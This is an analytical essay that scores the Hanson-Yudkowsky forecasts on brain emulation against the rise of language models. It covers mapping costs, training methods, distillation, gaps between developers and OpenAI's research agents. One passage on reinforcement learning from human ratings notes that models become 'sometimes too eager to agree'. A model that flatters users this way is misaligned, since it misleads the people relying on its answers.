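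Good models of neurons, rather than powerful enough computers, now look likely to be the last technology needed for brain emulation to be developed. Shulman's argument that one project could pull ahead is strongest in that case.

Mapping a large brain is still extremely expensive. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. Simple multiplication shows how much further it has to go:

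| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14 | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

These figures are only a rough guide, because mammal neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a full mouse programme would cost between $100 million and billions of dollars, assuming costs keep falling.

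They also estimate that 40 to 50 of today's best electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one in five years would take at least 120,000 microscopes. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or about 20 exabytes with the best compression now available. If people had to spend three and a half hours correcting each neuron, as they did for the human sample, the whole brain would take about 150 million working years.

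Governments have funded only the first steps. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a five-year, $150 million programme to develop methods for mapping whole brains, and two of its projects each aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect very large investments in human emulation only after someone has emulated a mouse, which fits Hanson's observation that an unfinished emulation is worth little.

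### Forecasts

The best-known forecast for human emulation dates from 2014, when Sandberg estimated a median arrival date of 2064. He used a computer to simulate many possible futures, drawing random dates from ranges he thought plausible for when computers, scanning and neuroscience would each be good enough. In each simulation, emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready, so the median date is later than it would be for any one of them. For example, if three independent technologies each have an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight.

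The method is sensible, but its result depends entirely on the input ranges, and Sandberg chose his before anyone had seen what language models could do. His assumptions about computers have since held up better than those about neuroscience, so it is hard to say whether he would now be more or less optimistic.

A more recent survey asked about both routes. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, questioned 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. A digital mind, in their definition, is any computer system that has subjective experience, which could be an emulation or a designed AI. These were the median probabilities that one would exist by a given year:

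| Year | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they judged that the first digital mind would most likely be an AI built by machine learning. They gave this second answer even though the definition of a digital mind favours emulation. A designed AI that outperformed every human but felt nothing would not count, while many people who doubt that software like today's can feel anything would accept that a faithful copy of a brain could. Machine learning would presumably have done even better if the question had been which route reaches human-level ability first, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In line with this, 89 per cent of participants thought a digital mind was unlikely to arrive before artificial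 general intelligence.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible and important. This may well have inflated the probabilities in the table, though it is less obvious why it would bias the comparison between emulation and machine learning. But few of the participants were neuroscientists, so the survey has the opposite weakness to one that asks only brain researchers.

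Forecasts for designed AI have meanwhile moved much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. A large but older survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave 2047, which is still 17 years before Sandberg's median.

### Whether AI will bring emulation sooner

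AI has already made brain mapping much less laborious. The human work per fly neuron fell from 11.2 hours to 19 minutes, a factor of 35, mostly because software now traces neurons automatically. The newest tracing programs make about a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier ones. AI also compresses the images.

How much more AI can help depends on what work remains after the tracing. In 2023 one group estimated that human correction made up more than 95 per cent of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. If AI removed that cost, the map would be more than 20 times cheaper, and further savings would have to come from cutting and imaging the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues think the latest software has already reduced the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. If they are right, better software alone cannot cut the remaining cost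 by much more than half.

Software also cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. One group trained neural networks to predict worm brain activity from recordings of 284 worms, and the predictions were good for about 20 seconds at most. If the trend the group found holds, extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. More capable AI might learn more from each recording, or design better experiments and run them in automated laboratories, but the worms would still have to be raised and imaged.

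An AI that could take over most of neuroscience, including the design of instruments and experiments, might bring emulation much sooner. This is the most plausible way for emulation to arrive within a few decades. But designed AI would already be doing the work of expert scientists by then, so emulation would come second, with help from the technology Hanson expected to arrive later. People might still want emulation for medical research or to preserve themselves, but those reasons differ from the ones that made emulations economically decisive in his scenario.

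AI could help emulation come first only if narrow tools for tracing cells and fitting brain models improved quickly while general AI stalled or governments held it back. The current state of the technology doesn't rule this out, but the delay would have to be very long, because the human brain is about a million times larger than the largest piece of it anyone has mapped.

### Whether emulation first would be safer

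Some people want emulation to come first whether or not they expect it to. In the years after the 2008 debate, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute tended to agree, though loosely, that this order would probably be safer. An emulation of a decent person starts out with that person's values, whereas a competitive AI project may choose whatever design is easiest to build. Trustworthy emulations could also help prevent a race in which AI developers neglect safety.

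The main objection to speeding up emulation is that the same research may lead to neuromorphic AI, which would have neither the human values of an emulation nor a design that its builders understand. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was among those who thought brain research could produce powerful AI well before an emulation. Having more time may also matter more than whether emulation or AI comes first, if the theory needed for safe AI takes decades and cannot be hurried. Laws and institutions for governing emulations might take just as long to build.

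Both views still have supporters. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people in the field hope for AI structured like the human brain, which might make it easier to align with human values. Mineault, who is scornful of fly uploads, co-wrote a 2024 roadmap on what neuroscience could do for AI safety. The 80,000 Hours profile, however, warns about neuromorphic AI.

The neuromorphic objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2014. It was most worrying when AI developers lacked a method that worked and might have found one in the brain. They now have one, and much of the recent borrowing has been from AI into brain modelling. For instance, the best predictions of activity in mouse visual cortex come from deep neural networks that learn from recordings and use no wiring map. Some risk remains, because a discovery about how brains learn from so little data could still be valuable to AI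 companies.

The case for emulation first has weakened more. On current forecasts, building emulations first would require holding back general AI for decades while neuroscience caught up. Some proposed restrictions would also work against it. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were divided on a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly towards thinking it would be good. They also considered brain simulations the most likely systems to have experiences, so such a ban would apply most clearly to emulations, while AI that most people regard as unconscious could continue to advance.

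## How language models compare with both expectations

While neuroscientists were mapping fly brains and cubic millimetres of cortex, AI companies built language models, a kind of machine that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had described. A language model learns from what people have written without copying anyone's brain, and the people who design it can't explain in detail how it thinks.

### How engineers make a language model

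Engineers start by collecting an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a number. The engineers then set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which lets the network use any earlier token to predict the next one. The parameters start as random numbers, so the network's first predictions are useless.

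During training, the network reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. After the words "The capital of France is", a network that gives "Paris" a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6, while one that gives it 90 per cent has a loss of 0.1. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

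At this stage the model is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists. Engineers therefore train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as running code the model has written.

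A programmer can write the core of the training program in a few hundred lines. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. So Hanson was right that a capable system contains a large number of details, and Yudkowsky was right that nobody has to enter them by hand.

### Getting knowledge out of people's heads

In the transcript *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson said that whole brain emulation was the most likely way "the content that's in our heads will end up in silicon." By content he meant a mind's many small pieces of knowledge and skill, which he thought mattered far more than its architecture, or overall design. He compared emulation to decoding a signal from aliens, which would be noise until someone cracked the code, and then the aliens' technical secrets would come pouring through.

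Hanson was right that machines would need a great deal of human content, but language models got it from writing, without the need for brain scanning. They also got it gradually, and companies could sell early versions to help pay for later ones.

In a 2008 discussion of Cyc, Hanson wrote that programs able to use its hand-entered facts should be "feasible well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings", since Cyc's facts were more structured. In a reply to Jotto999 (2022) in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack M. Davis wrote that language models seem to have clearly falsified this. Structured facts suit a logic program, which can use a statement only if its form is specified in advance, but a program that learns by prediction gains more from a large quantity of text, because the same fact appears in thousands of different wordings.

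Davis also quoted Hanson's view that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. That view also looks poor in hindsight, though Hanson could reply that language models' training data were hardly raw, because people had spent centuries putting what they knew into words.

Yudkowsky's expectation was closer to how language models developed. In 2011 he imagined an AI that "sucks a lot of information off the Internet" and absorbs it very quickly. But in his story, a small team first finds the key insights and builds an AI that can understand what it reads. Language models reversed this order, since they gained their understanding by training on a large part of the Internet.

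Writing also doesn't fully convey some skills. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on LessWrong, lists swinging an axe and calming a crying baby among those that people pass on mainly by practice. An emulation would inherit such skills from its original, while a language model gets only descriptions of them. Hanson's remark therefore holds up better for nursing or carpentry than for programming or mathematics, where people write down much more of what they do.

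### Deep insights and English sentences

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence is about architecture" and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". Language models did need inventions, such as the transformer and the decades-older method of calculating how each parameter affects the loss. But these are techniques for training large networks efficiently, and they do not explain intelligence the way Pearl's work explains causality. Yudkowsky was wrong about what the insights would be like, though his guess of about ten more might still be defensible, since nobody has agreed what counts as one.

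His own list of ways to build AI without understanding it is more damaging. The first item, running the best available neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, roughly describes what AI companies did, and he did not expect it to work. When someone in the 2011 audience asked about software that nobody understands, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that not understanding your own software is bad. Yudkowsky added that some people admire neural networks as if their own ignorance made the networks work better. He may well be right that such ignorance is dangerous, but companies built the most capable AI so far despite it.

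Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that "Knowledge isn't being able to repeat back English statements". He proposed testing an AI by replacing all the English names in it with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. He thought Cyc would fail almost completely, because the meaning of its facts was in the minds of the people reading them.

A language model faces something like this test from the beginning, since it receives every word as an arbitrary number. If engineers shuffled the numbers before training, it would learn just as well, because it infers how to use each word from the words around it. A reader of Hanson's 2008 post on Cyc had suggested why this might be possible. A long enough coded message has only one sensible decoding, and a large enough set of statements might determine what its words refer to in the same way. So Yudkowsky was right that storing sentences is not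 knowledge and that learning is what matters, but he underrated how much a program could learn from sentences alone.

### Scoring the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most thorough attempt to score the debate. The reviewer searched the 700-page book for predictions that could be checked against the following fifteen years, and asked whether a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson would have been less surprised by what happened.

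| Question | Whose prediction did better, according to the reviewer | An objection from the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky's | Hand-built knowledge may still be the right path, only a slow one |
| Would AI come before emulations? | Yudkowsky's | Language models may be a dead end, so AI is no closer |
| Could AIs easily exchange what they know? | Hanson's | Two separately trained language models cannot readily pool their knowledge |
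| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson's | What one model learns in training does not improve another |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson's | Computing power was little use until researchers found good methods |
| Is human content unimportant, given the right architecture? | Unclear | Current systems lean heavily on imitating human experts |
| Will AI take a few big insights? | Hanson's, on the likelier reading | The transformer was a simple idea, and later models mostly enlarged it |

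The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. But the questions about exchanging knowledge and improvements concern how far one project can pull ahead. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky's position on which route would come first looked "far more accurate", but counted this only slightly in his favour because both men had been very unsure of their dates. A year earlier, Christiano had replied to Jotto999 that the bet between emulation and AI was not yet settled but that "the writing is on the wall".

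Christiano also went back to Hanson's poll of AI researchers, in which Melanie Mitchell had estimated that analogical reasoning had moved 5 per cent of the way to human level in twenty years. Mitchell's own research used puzzles in which a program is shown how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Christiano tried ten of these on OpenAI's model in 2022, and it got nine right. The puzzles cover only a small part of human analogy, but a field moving at the rate Mitchell estimated should not have produced that result so soon.

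The dispute over computing power matters to which route comes first because Yudkowsky thought designed AI could work without much of it. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary after the 2011 debate, that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people "implement old methods more vigorously". He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". The reviewer thought this came close to describing the central trend of the next decade. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, combined known methods, and its main novelty was running them on graphics chips.

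According to one reply, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 440,000-fold increase in effective computing, and extra hardware accounts for about 70 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Other readers disputed the figure of 44, which comes from image recognition, and some thought algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware.

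A different objection was that the 2017 transformer paper would have helped researchers in 2008 more than today's chips would have. That seems plausible, but they would soon have needed the chips too. Another reader noted that running a model takes far less computing than training it, and that small models already run on laptops. This supports Yudkowsky's case a little, though the reviewer replied that those models were much weaker than the leading ones and did not keep learning.

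Yudkowsky's estimate that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop may still be true, since nobody has disproved it, but it was a poor guide to how AI would arrive. He later attributed the field's reliance on huge amounts of computing to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", and conceded that these limitations are often stable.

The scoring method has a weakness. Davis thought it was almost as easy to argue afterwards that events had not surprised your side as to argue for your side in the first place. A specific claim, such as Hanson's about Cyc and human writing, is therefore better evidence than a general feeling that the world matches one man's picture of it.

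### AlphaGo Zero and the later accounts

Hanson and Yudkowsky had tried to judge the debate themselves in October 2017, after the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It surpassed the best human players after three days and was simpler than earlier versions of AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two.

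Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to far surpassing any human, without any AI improving its own design. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He also admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it, because reality had turned out more extreme than his position.

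Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He accepted that researchers would find others, but denied that a few simple tools would be enough to do most of the jobs in an economy. In his experience, software that does many things is a complicated combination of tools, and managing the complexity is most of the work. As evidence, he wanted to see how complex the broadest systems turned out to be.

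A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view suggested that he would change his mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Language models come close to this. The same basic design, made larger and trained on more text, went from writing shaky paragraphs to translating, programming and answering questions in most academic subjects. Companies have since added tools, memory and other software around the models, which is closer to what Hanson expected, but the models could already do many kinds of tasks before most of these additions.

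Language models, the first broadly capable AI systems, took in as much human knowledge as engineers could find. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 people for data, more than for architecture. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a machine can do without human knowledge in a world with fixed rules. A game of Go contains everything a learner needs, including a clear result at the end, but most of life does not. According to the retrospective, DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II needed human games to get started.

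In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had scaled up and generalised much sooner than he had argued to Hanson. He said he had erred in the opposite direction from Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3 should exist, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that a complex architecture should generalise across many fields. GPT-3 did so with a simpler one. Yudkowsky recalled pointing out to Hanson that people design cars without having a part of the brain for it.

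The reviewer searched the book for that argument and could not find it. The book does contain a related claim, that nobody could build a machine to replace people in biology research without building one that could also learn many other jobs. That is a prediction of generality, and language models support it. It does not cover whether the design would be simple, so Yudkowsky deserves credit for half of what he later claimed.

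Hanson changed his mind less. After GPT-3 he still thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. This is consistent with his 2017 reply, which argued that one more powerful tool was weak evidence that the last tool needed for human-level AI was near. His forecast is much harder to defend in 2026, because language models do a wide range of skilled work and nobody has emulated a worm.

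### Predictors and imitators

By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a language model is at best a simulation of people, since nothing in its training requires it to match anyone's inner workings. It also has no particular person to match, because it learns from millions of writers at once. Under these definitions, Hanson's forecast can't be defended by calling a language model a loose emulation of people, even though it learned from them to write as they do.

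Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting human text is harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer could choose 103 and 149, multiply them, and write 15,347 first. A model predicting the page from left to right gets 15,347 first and has to factor it. A scientist can observe the result of an experiment and report it, but a model predicting the report has to predict the result. When a writer makes a mistake, the model needs enough information about the writer to predict which one.

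The mathematics of training supports the basic point. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, the average loss is

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the unpredictability that remains in the text even for an ideal reader. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they are the same. Human ability doesn't appear in the equation. A model that predicts as well as the best human can still reduce its loss, so training continues to improve it.

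The push may be weak, though, because lists of prime factors are a tiny part of the Internet, and a model can reduce its loss much more easily by learning grammar and common facts. Several readers also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task is harder than "being an actual human". People predict things too, but imperfectly, so comparing a perfect text predictor with an ordinary person involves different standards as well as different tasks. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant only that human ability is not the upper limit on the task. That claim is sound, but it is about what training rewards and doesn't establish what a given network will learn.

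The title of *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors* makes a more doubtful claim about what language models are. A reader there defended the rival term "simulator", which the pseudonymous writer janus uses for models that learn by prediction and can then generate new text by repeatedly choosing a next token. The two terms are compatible, since "predictor" describes how the model learns and "simulator" describes what people do with it afterwards.

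Training a model to predict text can also teach it more than its outputs show. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. A model that only predicts text will likewise give a weak student's answer when the text so far looks like a weak student's work, even if it could have given a better one. Engineers need some further method to bring out what the model has learned.

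### Reproducing particular people's answers

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well language models can stand in for people. They had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The participants answered questions from a large social survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answers 81 per cent of the time. The model matched their original answers 69 per cent of the time, which is 85 per cent as often as they matched themselves.

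That is less close to a copy than it sounds, because models that knew only facts such as a person's age, sex and politics reached 71 per cent on the same scale. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing what kind of person was answering, and the two-hour interview added 14 points. The interviews also gave no clear advantage in predicting how people would behave in economic games with real money.

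In a harder test, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of survey participants from many of their earlier answers, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. The results of the two tests can be reconciled, because a model can predict most answers correctly without predicting how people differ. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80 per cent of the time but can't identify who will say no. An emulation would have to reproduce those differences to be a copy of a particular person.

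Centaur is a model of experimental subjects in general. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in almost every experiment it was more accurate than the models psychologists had built for that task. It also made good predictions in some experiments that were unlike those in its training. After the extra training, its internal activity predicted people's brain scans more accurately.

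Critics doubt that Centaur makes choices the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the instructions for some tasks and found that Centaur could still predict the usual answers quite well, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the answers and was not always doing the task. Of these findings, only the brain-scan result concerns inner workings, and a statistical resemblance to brain activity is far less than Sandberg and Bostrom required.

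These models may still be useful for trying out survey questions or planning experiments. But they lack the original person's skill at a job, which made emulations valuable in Hanson's scenario. Imitating a lawyer's survey answers does not give a language model the lawyer's skill, and a model can do legal work without imitating any particular lawyer.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning takes language models further from their human sources. The prediction stage trains a model to match what the writer wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it to produce whatever scores highest, even if nobody would have written it.

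Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem 100 times and gets it right five times. The training program makes the steps in those five attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely, then repeats this with many other problems. Nobody needs to supply a solution if there is a reliable way to check one. Finding the factors of a large number may be hard, for example, but a program can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. A model trained this way can learn techniques that are rare in its training text or absent from it.

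When the score comes from human ratings instead, the model learns to give answers that people like, so it becomes more polite and consistent than the writers it learned from, and sometimes too eager to agree. Both kinds of training make it a worse imitation of an average person. For example, a useful assistant should avoid the many mistakes that an accurate imitation of a typical student would make on an exam.

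In a 2024 comment on Yudkowsky's post, one reader called the question of how far pure text prediction could go "academic", because companies were already using many other kinds of training. Some readers of the 2023 retrospective had argued that a machine trained on human text could never go far beyond people, just as a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would not be as intelligent as a human. AI's recent successes in mathematics count strongly against this as a forecast, but they do not show that prediction alone would have been enough.

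Reinforcement learning in language models still depends on what the model first learned from people. A network with random parameters that chose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular correct answer about once in 10^94 attempts, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. A model that has read millions of worked examples succeeds often enough to improve. The earlier versions of AlphaGo also learned from human games before self-play, but AlphaGo Zero later showed that the human games were unnecessary. The language models of 2026 still start from human writing. If a later system could reach the same breadth without it, Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human knowledge would look much more justified than it does now.

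## What language models show about leads between developers

Yudkowsky expected designed AI to come first and one project to outgrow the rest. With language models, he looks right about the route, but competition so far fits Hanson's picture better. Several companies have models of similar ability, and anyone can download one that matches what the leading companies were selling a few months ago. Whether this lasts may depend on how much of AI research AI systems take over.

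### How far apart the developers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained parameters that anyone may download and run. People can use a closed model only through its developer's services.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach benchmark scores that closed models already had. Days are easier to interpret than points, because a five-point gap may be large on one test and trivial on another. But the result still depends on which tests go into the score, so it helps to compare several measurements.

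The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish, in human working hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide figures for cybersecurity. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested open and closed models itself and looked for older closed models that performed about as well as the new open ones. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

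| What the comparison covers | How far the leading open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Overall benchmark score, December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 177 days for Amazon's Ergo (American) |
| Index of many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, British government tests | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026 | 6–7 months |
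| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the smaller figures understate how far open-weight models lag. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, but this is harder when they have never seen the questions. The gap was wider a few years ago, though. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that open-weight models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until July 2024. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an open-weight model nearly equaled it by that December.

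None of these figures strictly measures the lead, because the leader's nearest competitor is usually another closed company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared companies on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and for a while its models were the best available. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, and it then took the lead. This change of leader is hard to reconcile with one project steadily outgrowing the rest.

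The comparisons all use released models, and the leading companies have better ones in-house. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that data OpenAI published in November 2026 include an unreleased model clearly ahead of the company's newest public one. The true gap between developers is larger than the measured one if the leaders hold models back for longer than their followers do. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and three months after that release an open-weight rival publishes an equally good model that it has used internally for one month. The release dates suggest a three-month lead, but the company is really six months ahead. Leaders probably do hold models back for longer, since a follower with few customers gains a lot from publishing quickly.

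Even so, the gaps are probably still under a year, the limit Hanson put on the leading emulation project's head start. He expected a short lead because he thought there were few ways to emulate a brain. His reasoning also fits language models, although he had not applied it to them, since in practice nearly every leading developer trains large transformers on text and then uses reinforcement learning.

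### How discoveries leak

Developers learn partly by reading each other's research. Google published the transformer, so every competitor could use it. Companies have become more secretive since, but secrecy has delayed their competitors very little. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper describing the method. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

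People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after working on GPT-3. Within a few years Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for the lead. Hanson had expected human projects to leak knowledge in this way. A company whose AI did most of its research would leak less because it would have fewer people who could leave.

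A third channel is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The model that learns is called the student and the other the teacher. If the student can see the probabilities q_T that the teacher gives to each possible next token, it can train to match them by reducing

−Σ q_T ln q_S

where q_S stands for the student's own probabilities and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide most of these probabilities and return only text. That does not prevent distillation. If the student trains on text the teacher has written, its average loss over many samples approaches the same sum. A rival therefore needs more examples, but no access to the teacher's parameters.

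DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared two ways of training a model with 32 billion parameters. Extensive reinforcement learning brought it to 47 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples, including R1's outputs, brought it to 72.6 per cent. R1 itself, which is about twenty times larger, scored 79.8 per cent. For a small model, then, learning from a stronger model's outputs worked much better than repeating the stronger model's training process, and it cost less.

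Distillation gives a follower a way to catch up, but no obvious way to get ahead. DeepSeek's researchers thought that advancing the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. A developer that used its best model only for its own research, as Shulman thought a leading emulation project might, would prevent rivals from distilling it, although staff could still leave and rivals could still make the same discoveries independently.

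### What it costs to compete

Training now costs too much for the small team with modest hardware that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

A developer has to pay for failed experiments and for serving its customers as well as for the training run itself. Few organizations can afford all of this.

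Computing power is concentrated as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The United States had about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large to be due to sampling.

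This does not look much like an open market either. Hanson had expected dozens of groups to attempt emulation once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. A new company now needs far more than that to lead in language models, though a follower can spend less. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Catching up costs much more than this, because the figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Still, followers have stayed within months of companies that spend much more.

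On Mozilla's list of the best models in September 2026, the top four were closed and the next four were open. So a handful of developers lead, with a somewhat larger group close behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether the second group keeps up will depend on money, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. It also predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that gives its model away sees much less of that feedback because other people run the model on their own computers.

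### Copies of an AI researcher

In Shulman's scenario, an emulation project pulls ahead by copying its best engineers. An AI company can already do something similar with software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a programming environment. The company doesn't have to scan a brain, and it can run as many copies of an agent as its computers can hold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that until June the company's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's November update put the daily figure at $2,400, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI does not pay those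 prices, but chips that run its research agents can't serve customers at the same time, so the old dispute about wholesale prices and opportunity cost now applies to real companies.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results:

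| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | — | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | — | 25% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent could do, so the rates don't measure what share of all research AI can perform. OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

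A simple calculation shows why the remaining human work matters so much. Suppose that AI takes over a share a of the work in a research project and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then runs

1/(1 − a)

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 90 per cent makes research 10 times as fast, and 99 per cent makes it 100 times as fast. So the first half of the work brings a modest gain, and the last few per cent bring nearly all of it. OpenAI's September post makes the same point in words, warning that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

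Shulman's model left out this stage because an emulated engineer could do everything the original could. Language models have taken over the work piece by piece, so a developer gets some of the benefit early, and its rivals can see what is happening. The formula also leaves out computing power. An experiment that needs ten thousand chips for a week will still need them if an AI designed it. In August, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but it had also bought many more chips and could not tell how much of the increase came from agents.

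### The acceleration of early 2026

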